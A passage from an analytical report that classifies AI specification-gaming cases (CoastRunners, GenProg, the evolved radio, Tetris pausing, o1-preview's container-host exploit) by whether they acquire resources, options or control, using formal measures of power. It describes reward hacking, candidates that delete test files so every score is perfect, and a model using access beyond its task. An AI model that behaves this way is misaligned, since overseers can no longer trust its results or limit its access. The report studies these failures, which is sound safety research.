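# Criteria for classifying a specification-gaming case as resource, option or control acquisition

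## Specification gaming and what counts as acquiring something

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, illustrates this with a robot arm. The designers wanted the arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

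A system that games its specification often gains only a high score. Sometimes it also seems to gain something more widely useful, such as extra computing time, more courses of action, or control over other agents or its own scoring. These gains matter to AI safety researchers because they resemble power-seeking, which is acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A single case can be both specification gaming and power-seeking, although Rose Hadshar treated them separately in a 2023 review of the evidence on power-seeking.

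Published definitions of power, side effects and reward tampering suggest four tests for whether an agent has gained resources, options or control: whether the gain would help an agent pursue many different goals, whether the agent changed its environment in a lasting way, whether other agents can achieve less afterwards, and whether the agent gained influence over the process that produces its reward. The people who reported the known cases seldom applied these tests. Most verdicts in this report, such as "the boat acquired no resource", therefore come from applying the definitions to the reported cases. Where a researcher reached the verdict, the report names that researcher.

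### The boat race

The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had trained a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, on a video game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other players. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and put the game into an internal benchmark for measuring how well such agents race.

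The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Clark and Amodei found this harmless and amusing in a game, but took it as a sign that, more generally, designers often cannot write down exactly what they want and instead use a proxy that is easy to measure. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that the scoring rule alone did not produce the behaviour. With a slightly different layout of targets, or a track without a lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. This is why Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification"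 broadly, to include the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment.

### Policies, rewards and the two meanings of "reward hacking"

A few terms from reinforcement learning help describe the boat race more exactly. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the race, this is roughly where each boat is, how it is moving and which targets are standing. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, which in CoastRunners is the points for hitting a target. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the value of a policy is its average return.

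Writers on AI often say "reward hacking" where others say "specification gaming", and they use it in two senses worth distinguishing. In the first, training leads the policy to exploit a misspecified reward function, so it earns high reward through conduct that the developers never wanted to reward, as in the boat race.

The term can also mean gaming a task, where a model that has finished training is given a task in words and cheats on it. In a 2024 security exercise with a broken target, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview model used a misconfigured system on the host to start a container that printed the answer. A model receives no reward when it cheats in this way. It may have learned the habit from a faulty training reward, but that is a separate claim and requires separate evidence. Conversely, a training reward can favour flattery without the model cheating on any task. DeepMind's definition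 of specification gaming covers both senses, because the literal objective can be a reward function or an instruction.

For the training-reward sense there is a formal definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, which one can think of as the true one and the proxy. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under the first and J₂(π) for its value under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

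J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of measures is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score on one measure while lowering it on the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 to a clean attic and 0 to the other two rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy, and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. The proxy and the owner's values are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy instead assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, no choice of rooms can produce such a reversal.

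Under this strict definition, Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that randomise their actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Nearly any realistic proxy is therefore hackable in principle, though a given training run may not end in a hack. The inequality in the definition compares two rankings of behaviour and has no term for what the agent has at the end, what it could do next, or whom it can direct. A policy can therefore hack its reward thoroughly without gaining anything it could use elsewhere.

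### Resource, option and control

"Acquiring something" can mean at least three things. A resource is a stock, such as energy, computing time, money or access, that its holder can use for more than one purpose. A twenty-euro note, for example, can pay for groceries or a train fare. An option is an outcome the agent could bring about from its present state if it chose to. Someone with a valid passport has the option of flying abroad next week. Control is the ability to determine what another agent or process does, including the process that scores the agent. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has control over the learner's car.

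By these definitions, a high score alone is not a resource. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the boat could spend its points on anything. By contrast, Victoria Krakovna's list *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent in the Atari game Q\*bert that lured an opponent off a cliff, earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated the manoeuvre forever. Those points gave the agent something it could use, though only inside the game.

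Researchers also use the word "resource" more loosely than this. Dharna and colleagues write that agents treat every quirk of their world as a resource to exploit. A bug in a physics simulator may well be useful, but it is not a stock, because an agent that exploits it does not have more of anything afterwards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), by contrast, describes simulations of artificial life in which digital organisms compete for processor cycles and storage space. Both are limited stocks, and an organism cannot use what another is using.

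An agent that games its specification can raise its reward by giving up control, which a power-seeking agent would try to keep. In a research environment built on the strategy game StarCraft II, teams of learning agents fight small battles, with each agent steering one unit. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they could control their units. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting. This raised the rewards, so the researchers thought training was on course.

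### The baseline

Before saying that an agent acquired something, an evaluator has to choose a baseline for comparison, decide who is supposed to hold the gain, and draw a boundary between the task and the rest of the world. None of these choices has a single right answer, and each can change the verdict.

Whether an agent has acquired something depends on the baseline used for comparison. The three most natural candidates are the agent's starting state, what would have happened had it done nothing, and what would have happened had it solved the task as intended. OpenAI's post doesn't make these comparisons, but it describes the boat in enough detail to try all three.

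Compared with the starting state, the boat has gained a large score and a position beside three targets that keep reappearing. It has presumably also lost the option of winning the race, since after enough laps of the lagoon the other boats are too far ahead to catch. The weakness of this baseline is that it attributes every change since the start to the agent, including changes the game makes by itself.

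The circling boat can also be compared with one that never leaves the start line. Neither finishes, so the lost chance of winning drops out of the comparison. The remaining differences are the circling boat's many points and some collisions that the other boats might otherwise have avoided. This is a cleaner measure of what the agent itself brought about. But a boat that raced as intended would also come out far ahead of an idle one, so a gain over doing nothing does not distinguish gaming from doing the task well.

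If the baseline is the intended solution, the circling boat is compared with a boat that completes the course. Its gain is then only the extra points it scored over that boat, offset by its failure to finish. Anything the intended solution would also have produced doesn't count as a gain. For example, a cleaning robot that charges its battery before it starts has acquired energy relative to the starting state, but none relative to the intended solution if charging was part of the job.

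The intended solution is the most informative of the three baselines for deciding whether the gaming brought in anything extra, but it is also the hardest to define. A race has many acceptable finishes with different scores, and in open-ended tasks the designer may have had no particular solution in mind. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of unexpected solutions, with the flipped Lego block at one end and, at the other, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. If so, the baseline is also vague, and in borderline cases two careful people could disagree about what was extra.

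### The holder

A learning system can gain something during a single run that the trained system doesn't keep. In CoastRunners, the boat loses its points and its place in the lagoon when the game restarts. The trained policy does keep the disposition to head for the lagoon, which training has fixed in its parameters. It is doubtful that this counts as acquiring anything, since a habit that earns points on one track is hardly a resource or an option of wider use. The same distinction applies to language models. A password that a model finds during a session is available only in that session, unless the model can store it somewhere a later session will read it.

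Evolutionary algorithms add a third level. These algorithms score a population of candidate solutions, then create the next generation by making small changes to the best scorers. One of them, GenProg, repairs faulty computer programs. Lehman and colleagues describe a GenProg experiment in which candidates scored well if their output was close to a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, but the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

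The size of the gain depends on whether the holder is the individual program or the population. The candidate that deleted the files gained a perfect score but no advantage over its competitors, which received the same score without doing anything. The population gained much more, because every member escaped the test at once and the scores no longer distinguished between candidates. In experiments where selection acts on groups of candidates over time, the population is usually the more informative level, though it strains the ordinary idea of an agent that acquires things, because no member chose the outcome or could make further use of it.

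### The task boundary

The task boundary separates what the designer meant the agent to use or affect from everything else. A case from electronics shows why it matters. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which an evolutionary algorithm designed circuits on real hardware. Layzell built a board with a matrix of programmable switches that could connect a handful of components in any combination. He gave it ten transistors and set the algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to time such a circuit, and Layzell wanted to see whether evolution could do without one.

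The algorithm configured each candidate physically, waited five milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and sampled the output 20 times over two milliseconds. The score increased with the strength of the output signal. Above 60 cycles a second, it also increased as the frequency approached the target and became more constant. Layzell rewarded signal strength even when the signal was noise, because loose transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance and the search needed something to build on.

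Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within one percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from personal computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a high score. The circuit board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. Bringing a hand close to one of these circuits raised its output voltage.

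Whether the circuit took something from outside its task depends on where we draw the boundary. If the boundary includes only the board and its power supply, the circuit did, because the signal that earned the score came from other machines; if it includes the whole laboratory, the circuit used nothing from outside. Skalse and colleagues take the narrower view when they list the case among their examples of reward hacking, because the circuit picked up a signal from the oscillators of neighbouring machines instead of building its own oscillator.

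The wider line has some merit. Bird and Layzell deliberately left the search unconstrained so that circuits could use any physical property of their surroundings, and they present the radio as a success, a device that had constructed a new kind of sensor that no experimenter had specified. But Layzell's stated goal was an oscillator, and a circuit that repeats a nearby computer's signal stops working when that computer is switched off. The narrower line is therefore better for judging the circuit as an oscillator. Even then, "take" is too strong. The circuit depended on something outside the boundary but did not acquire it, since the computers lost nothing when it picked up their emissions and it stored nothing that it could have used for another purpose.

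In earlier experiments at the same laboratory, some circuits used the oscilloscope that measured them as an electrical path to ground, and they failed when someone unplugged it. Other oscillators worked until someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. Bird and Layzell suspect that these were sensitive to tiny disturbances in the voltage supply. An agent can cross the task boundary without gaming its objective. The soldering-iron circuits relied on something beyond the board, but they did what Layzell wanted, at least for a while, so they are poor examples of specification gaming. The boat did the reverse, gaming its objective with only the water, targets and controls that the game provided.

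In many cases, nobody had defined the boundary of the task before the agent did something unexpected. Krakovna and colleagues point out that most of the assumptions agents exploit are details that never occurred to the designer. Layzell, for example, neither forbade nor permitted the use of radio waves. Anyone classifying such a case has to reconstruct the boundary from what the designer would have said if asked, and that reconstruction is open to dispute. A verdict that an agent took something from outside its task is therefore worth little without a statement of where the boundary was.

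### Where the cases are on record

Three collections provide real cases for applying these distinctions. The best known is Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which held around 60 examples when DeepMind published its article in 2020. A copy from 2024 is about the same size. It is an alphabetical table with columns for the title, a short description, the researchers' names and links to the original source. It has no column for the kind of loophole or for what the agent gained.

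Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for first-hand stories, chose 32 of the 90 submissions, and sorted them into four groups. The first covers misspecified fitness functions, which are scoring rules that diverge from what the experimenter wanted. The second, unintended debugging, covers exploits of software or hardware bugs. The third contains solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and the fourth contains solutions that turned out to resemble ones found in nature. All the cases involve surprise, but only the first two groups concern loopholes.

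*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, is its sequel and extends the search to machine learning in general. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 newly documented accounts by the scientists involved. They use five categories, which they describe as somewhat overlapping: superhuman performance, flaws in the objective, flaws in the environment, failures involving large general-purpose models, and scientific discovery. The distinction between flawed objectives and flawed environments bears most on specification gaming. An agent exploits a flawed objective when it stays within the intended mechanics but is rewarded for the wrong thing. It exploits a flawed environment when the simulator, the rules or the hardware let it achieve the objective, which may be sound, in a way the designers thought they had ruled out.

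That division is by kind of loophole, and in some cases it depends on how the researchers closed the loophole. Dharna and colleagues file the StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds under environmental flaws because the researchers changed the rules at the boundary of the arena. They write that the case would have gone under flawed objectives if the researchers had instead subtracted reward for the same behaviour. The agents would have done and gained the same things in either case, so the category cannot show what an agent acquired. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, does not show this either. It lists the boat race as an unintentional failure caused by an AI, under the broad heading of AI system safety, failures and limitations.

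Counting cases in either collection would also be a poor way to measure how often gaming comes with acquisition, because the counts would depend more on how the editors chose cases than on how AI systems behave. Lehman and colleagues selected for surprise. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged tests of whether a model would manipulate or coerce someone, which are the tests most likely to reveal an attempt to gain control.

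Short retellings introduce errors of their own. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in a standard suite of Atari environments, although OpenAI ran it on its own software, Universe. That error is harmless, but the GenProg entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* omits details that matter for classification. It reports that the algorithm learned to delete the target files and output nothing, without mentioning that a single candidate deleted them and all the others also received perfect scores. A reader relying on the list alone would have no reason to ask who gained from the deletion.

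## Is the gain useful for many different goals?

A gain passes the general-usefulness test if it would help an agent pursue many different goals, including goals the agent does not have. A hundred euros passes easily because it would help someone who wants to travel as well as someone who wants to mend a roof. A key to a single filing cabinet barely passes. The boat's position in the CoastRunners lagoon was excellent for collecting points, but it would have helped with almost nothing else a boat can do in that game.

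The test rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for reaching almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as its most prominent advocates. Bostrom calls an intermediate goal convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. The most obvious candidate is staying alive. Others are acquiring resources and information, and keeping one's options open. Omohundro and Bostrom say little about power as such, but it is central to Joseph Carlsmith's (2022) argument. He argues that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition, so an agent that pursues a problematic objective will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power.

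Bostrom also concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these intermediate goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that usefulness alone does not establish this. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The general-usefulness test requires only that a gain could help an agent with many goals, so an evaluator can apply it without deciding whether the agent would have gone out of its way to get that gain.

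The test applies to both resources and options, but resources tend to pass it more fully. A resource such as money or computing time improves an agent's prospects a little, whatever the agent wants. A new option improves them only if the agent prefers the new outcome to everything it could already bring about. A visa for Norway doesn't help someone who would rather go to Spain and could already go there.

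### A formula for general usefulness

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a number, which they call POWER. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. They leave the reward function open and ask how well an agent could do from each state, on average, if someone drew its goal at random:

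POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

The state whose POWER we want is s. R is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and D is the probability distribution R is drawn from. E_{R∼D} is the average over draws of R from D. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead has weight γ to the power t. V\*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, the highest return any policy can achieve from s under R.

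Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over which state it starts in. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards at each step, and keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

They then define power-seeking as a comparison between two actions. At a state s, action a seeks more POWER than action a′ when

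E_{s_a∼T(s,a)}[POWER_D(s_a, γ)] ≥ E_{s_a′∼T(s,a′)}[POWER_D(s_a′, γ)].

T(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after taking action a in state s, and s_a is a state drawn from it. Action a counts as seeking more POWER than a′ if it leads, on average, to at least as much POWER.

This definition requires only that an action lead to at least as much POWER as the alternative, so when two actions lead to equal POWER, each "seeks more" than the other. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent gained anything should require a strict inequality. The definition also compares an action with an alternative action, not with the agent's situation beforehand. An agent can therefore seek POWER and still end up with less than it had, if the alternative would have left it with even less.

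### From outcomes to a number

The formula becomes simple when every choice is final. Suppose that an agent in state s must move to one of k other states and then stays there forever. Suppose also that the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The best policy is to move to the state with the highest reward, which we can call M. The optimal value is then

V\*_R(s, γ) = R(s) + γM + γ²M + … = R(s) + γM/(1 − γ).

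Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M. POWER is therefore the average of the highest of k random numbers and doesn't depend on the discount rate. All k numbers fall below x with probability x^k, so the average of the highest is the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1).

In Turner and colleagues' example, a state that the agent cannot leave has a POWER of 1/2, and a state with two outcomes that it can keep has a POWER of 2/3. Three permanent outcomes give 3/4, and a thousand give about 0.999. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that POWER never falls below the average reward when rewards are independent and have the same distribution. POWER equals that average when only one future is open, and it is highest when the agent can reach every state in one step and stay in any of them.

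A resource affects POWER through the outcomes it makes reachable. Suppose a robot can reach two rooms on a half-charged battery and four on a full one, and must stay in the room it picks. Its POWER is 2/3 with half a charge and 4/5 with a full charge. The formula has no separate term for energy, so the evaluator includes the battery level in the description of the state, and the extra charge counts through the rooms it adds.

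Outcomes that the agent cannot keep, or can reach only after a wait, count for less. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it has to come straight back from the neighbour. For an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, this position has a POWER of about 0.58, between the values for one and two permanent outcomes. Turner also gives a rule for forced delay. If the agent must pass through ℓ states without a choice before it reaches a state with POWER P, its POWER at the beginning is

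(1 − γ^ℓ) · (average reward) + γ^ℓ · P.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a position that offers a hundred permanent outcomes after ten forced steps is worth only 0.67 at the start, about the same as one that offers two outcomes immediately. So how generally useful something is depends partly on how patient we assume the agent is.

Reversible gains barely increase POWER if the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that when two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so an agent that can pick up or put down a tool in one step has almost as much POWER without the tool as with it.

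### The Tetris program that paused forever

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents a general method for automating Nintendo games. One program infers what counts as "winning" from a human's play, and a second searches for the sequences of button presses that win the most. Murphy reported in a talk that the method works on dozens of games without modification, with some results impressive and others "hilariously bad". In Tetris, the program paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing, a case included in Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples.

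Turner and colleagues did not analyse this case, but their definition can be applied to it with a simple model. Just before defeat, the program can either let the next piece fall, which ends the game, or press pause. In this model, the game-over screen is permanent, and a paused program can either stay paused forever or resume and lose. The paused state therefore has two permanent outcomes and a POWER of 2/3, compared with one outcome and a POWER of 1/2 for game over. Pausing thus counts as seeking more POWER than playing on.

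However, the program gained almost nothing. Its only additional outcome was a frozen screen, from which it could neither score nor place a piece. Pausing also didn't increase its POWER, which was already 2/3 just before it pressed the button because both outcomes were one step away. The program preserved an option that the next piece would have removed, but it didn't acquire a new one.

The Tetris program's pause is a limiting case of avoiding a final state, which Turner and colleagues regard as important. In their Pac-Man example, a player next to a ghost can die by going left, or can stay alive and keep thousands of possible futures open. They prove that if an agent maximises average reward, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of those functions look nothing like Pac-Man's score. The Tetris program also avoided a final state, but so late that only one other outcome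 was left. Both cases are classified the same way under the definition, so the classification should also state how many outcomes the agent kept open.

### Organisms that bred their own food

A clearer gain appears in an artificial-life simulation by Larry Yaeger (1994), also on Krakovna's list. The organisms needed energy to survive, but giving birth used none. One species evolved a sedentary life spent mostly mating. The parents ate their children, or used them as mates to produce more children to eat.

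Energy is clearly useful for many different goals, at least within the simulation, and it is a resource in the strict sense. An organism would also need energy to explore or to compete with others, and an organism without energy dies and has no further choices. Because giving birth used no energy, parents could gain energy by producing children and eating them. The children they did not eat could produce more.

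The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Compared with an organism that does nothing and starves, the species gained all of its energy. Foraging would also have provided energy, so compared with a forager the species gained only the effort it saved. That saving was still generally useful, because an organism that feeds itself without moving could in principle spend the saved effort on something else, although this species apparently spent it on more mating.

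### Access to a container host

The o1-preview security exercise involved a more realistic resource. OpenAI (2024) described the exercise in the o1 system card, its report on pre-release safety tests. A version of the model without the final safety training was supposed to break into a container, an isolated environment for running software, and retrieve hidden text, but the container had failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's testing system.

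The model could not connect, so it searched the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the system that managed containers on the host machine. It used that system to find the broken container and briefly tried to diagnose the fault. When it could not repair the container, it started a modified copy that displayed the text.

OpenAI considered this behaviour benign and within the system administration and troubleshooting it expects of its models. It added that the case "reflects key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model, when given an impossible goal, gathered more resources (access to the host) and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. This is one of the few cases in which the people who reported the behaviour also judged whether it resembled power-seeking.

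The general-usefulness test supports the second half of that verdict, because the ability to list containers and start new ones would help with many tasks besides this exercise. The intended solution would also have given the model some access, but only to a container that OpenAI had made vulnerable on purpose, not to the host. The behaviour can still be called benign, since OpenAI's reassurance concerned what the model did with the access, while usefulness depends on what the access could do. OpenAI also noted that its infrastructure did not rely on this barrier for security and remained secure, which limits what the model could have done with the access.

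POWER in its original form does not handle this case well. It assumes optimal choices throughout, and a model that always chose optimally could have gone straight to the host, which was exposed from the beginning. Discovering the host therefore adds little to the model's POWER. Turner and colleagues recognise this problem and illustrate it with a lottery. For each of us, some series of choices ends with the jackpot, but we would not normally count that as power, since we don't know which choices to make.

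Their remedy is to calculate POWER from the best policy the agent knows for each goal, instead of the best policy that exists. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five permanent outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Under this version, o1-preview did gain POWER when it found the exposed system. This version is the better choice for classifying language models, because much of what the models gain in such cases is knowledge of what they can already do.

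### Which goals, and which outcomes?

POWER is an average, so it depends on which goals we average over, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If the only goal we average over is being in a particular inescapable state, that state has the highest possible POWER. Someone who wanted to argue that the Tetris program wasn't seeking power could therefore look for a set of goals for which pausing gains nothing.

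Turner and colleagues respond by comparing states under many distributions at once. They start with any distribution over rewards and swap which states receive which rewards, in every possible way. They then count how many of the resulting distributions give one state more POWER than another, and how many give it less. They prove that if the futures available from the first state include a relabelled copy of those available from the second, at least as many of these distributions give the first state more POWER as give it less. The paused state meets that condition in the model above. Even the goal of seeing the game-over screen produces only a tie, because a paused program can resume and lose.

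This makes the direction of the verdict robust, but it treats every swap as equally relevant. Thorstad objects that swapped goals may have little to do with the goals an agent could plausibly have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Exchanging the two numbers is a single swap, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Listing more crimes adds more swaps that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. This is a serious objection to predicting behaviour by counting reward functions, but a weaker one to a test of usefulness, which makes no prediction about the agent. Still, an evaluator would do better to average over goals that people might give such a system than over every assignment of numbers to states.

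The choice of outcomes causes more trouble. Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If we replace the single shut-down state with a large enough Dreamland, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, Dreamland offers an easy way to make agents safe. If we instead say that a sophisticated agent would regard these harmless activities as much the same, we can no longer conclude much from the number of states.

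The same trick works on Tetris. Suppose the game-over screen lets the program permanently choose one of nine background colours. Game over now has nine outcomes and a POWER of 9/10. A paused program can reach those nine and also stay paused, so if it is very patient its POWER is 10/11. The advantage of pausing has shrunk from 1/6 to 1/110, though the play hasn't changed. For a very impatient agent, game over even has a higher POWER than pausing, because the colours are an extra step away from the paused state.

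An evaluator can limit this problem by listing the outcomes before calculating anything, and by merging outcomes that no plausible goal would distinguish. Merging the nine colours into one outcome in this way restores the original figures. But the evaluator has to judge which differences matter, because the formula does not determine this. A POWER value is hard to interpret without the list of outcomes used to calculate it.

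### How much usefulness is enough?

Almost anything is useful for more than one goal, so the test needs a threshold. A minimum increase in POWER works badly as that threshold. Pausing Tetris raises POWER by 1/6 compared with losing. An agent that already has five permanent outcomes has a POWER of 5/6, and since the maximum is 1, even a million more outcomes would add less than 1/6. Any minimum high enough to exclude the pause would therefore also exclude the gain of a million outcomes.

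One could also count the share of goals that the gain helps. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, pausing helps with half of goals, those for which the frozen screen has a higher reward than the game-over screen. Going from five outcomes to a million helps with nearly every goal, because the best outcome is almost certainly one of the new ones. Adding a single outcome to 999 existing ones helps with only one goal in a thousand. A rule that a gain must help with more than half of goals would include the large expansion but exclude the single addition and, narrowly, the pause.

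An option can have a higher average benefit across goals than another and still be the best choice for fewer of them. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. It leads to everything lasting that the second route offers and to something more, but for the other two-thirds it is a detour. An evaluator should therefore report separately how many goals the gain helps and by how much. The threshold is still a matter of convention, and borderline cases such as the pause will fall on either side of it depending on the model.

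### Other ways to measure power

Tarsney models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy gives a probability distribution over the outcomes, which he calls a lottery. Instead of using a single average, he says an agent has more power when a wider range of lotteries is available to it, and he gives four precise definitions of "wider". He then asks what a random agent would do, where a random agent is one that maximises expected utility and whose preferences we know almost nothing about.

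| Tarsney's notion | The first position gives more power than the second if | Choice of a random agent | Does pausing Tetris give more power than losing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the second offers, and more | more likely the first | Yes |
| Interiority | the second's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range of the first's | the first, with probability 1 | No |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling outcomes | the first at least as likely | Yes |
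| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling outcomes | more likely the first | No |

The last column applies Tarsney's definitions to the simplified Tetris model, assuming there is at least one further outcome, such as a longer game, that the program can no longer reach. Pausing adds lotteries that mix a frozen screen with defeat, but it doesn't help an agent that wants the further outcome. Interiority requires an improvement in every direction. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could provide this, because they can make an agent more effective at whatever it pursues. His first two notions thus precisely define the difference between gaining an option and gaining an all-purpose resource.

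Inclusion and interiority are both very demanding, as Tarsney says. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so these notions will rarely rank the alternatives. Even o1-preview's access to the host fails interiority if the list of outcomes includes events that no container could influence. Interiority therefore describes an ideal resource well but is too strict a requirement for real ones.

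Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions in a way that also tells us which position a random agent is more likely to choose. His counterexample has three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

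An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, where it can avoid the worst outcome and has an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 prefers the second, where it has a better chance of the best outcome and an expected utility of 3/5 instead of 1/2. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which position offers more power. POWER assigns a number to every state only because we have already chosen a distribution of goals. Some verdicts under the general-usefulness test will therefore have to be "undecided".

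Empowerment, an older measure, is defined without reference to goals. Christoph Salge and colleagues described it in 2014 as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes a fixed number of steps later, or roughly how much the agent's actions can affect what it will observe. Turner and colleagues report that in a deterministic world with discrete states, this reduces to the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. A paused Tetris game has two such outcomes, which gives one bit, and game over has one, which gives zero. Empowerment is therefore higher for pausing than for losing, as POWER is. But empowerment rises from about 2.3 bits for five outcomes to about 10 for a thousand, while POWER would hardly change.

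Turner and colleagues raise two objections to empowerment. The evaluator has to choose the number of steps arbitrarily, and in one example the result depends on whether it is even or odd. Empowerment can also give two positions the same score although one allows more control. In their example, one position lets an agent choose its intermediate and final states independently, while in the other the first choice settles both. They concede that a modified version might handle these cases. Empowerment is a useful check for classifying cases when nobody can agree on a distribution of goals, but it still depends on how we count outcomes.

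### What the theorems leave open

Passing the test shows that a gain is useful, but not that an agent would seek it at other people's expense. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish this either, because they concern agents that preserve their options, in particular by avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help explain how an agent already trying to disempower people could succeed, but does not show that an agent would try. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but only as a conjecture.

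Thorstad adds that seeking POWER is compatible with almost any motive, such as wanting to save the whales, because POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve goals. Tarsney makes a related point with friends ordering a pizza. If each would happily accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order without anyone losing power.

The theorems also assume an agent that chooses optimally in a fully observable world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues caution that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems rarely choose optimally. We can still calculate the POWER of a paused game, but we cannot cite the theorems as evidence that Murphy's program, or o1-preview, tends to seek power in general.

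It is better to state where a gain is useful than to exclude all gains made in games and simulations. Excluding them would discard most of the known cases and miss the difference, within a simulation, between organisms that merely score well and organisms that can do more than before. Yaeger's organisms obtained energy that served almost every purpose available to them in the simulation but was useless outside it. Access to the container host was useful on a real machine for purposes unrelated to the exercise, which makes it the stronger case, even though the model used it only once and only to finish its task.

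## Does the change to the environment last?

The persistence test is whether an agent made a lasting change to its environment. It is based on the idea that acquiring something means still having it later, so someone who borrows a pen to sign a form hasn't acquired it.

A change to the environment can last in three senses. It may remain after the agent stops acting. It may remain after the end of the episode or session, meaning one run of a game or one conversation with a language model. Or it may be irreversible, so that the agent cannot undo it.

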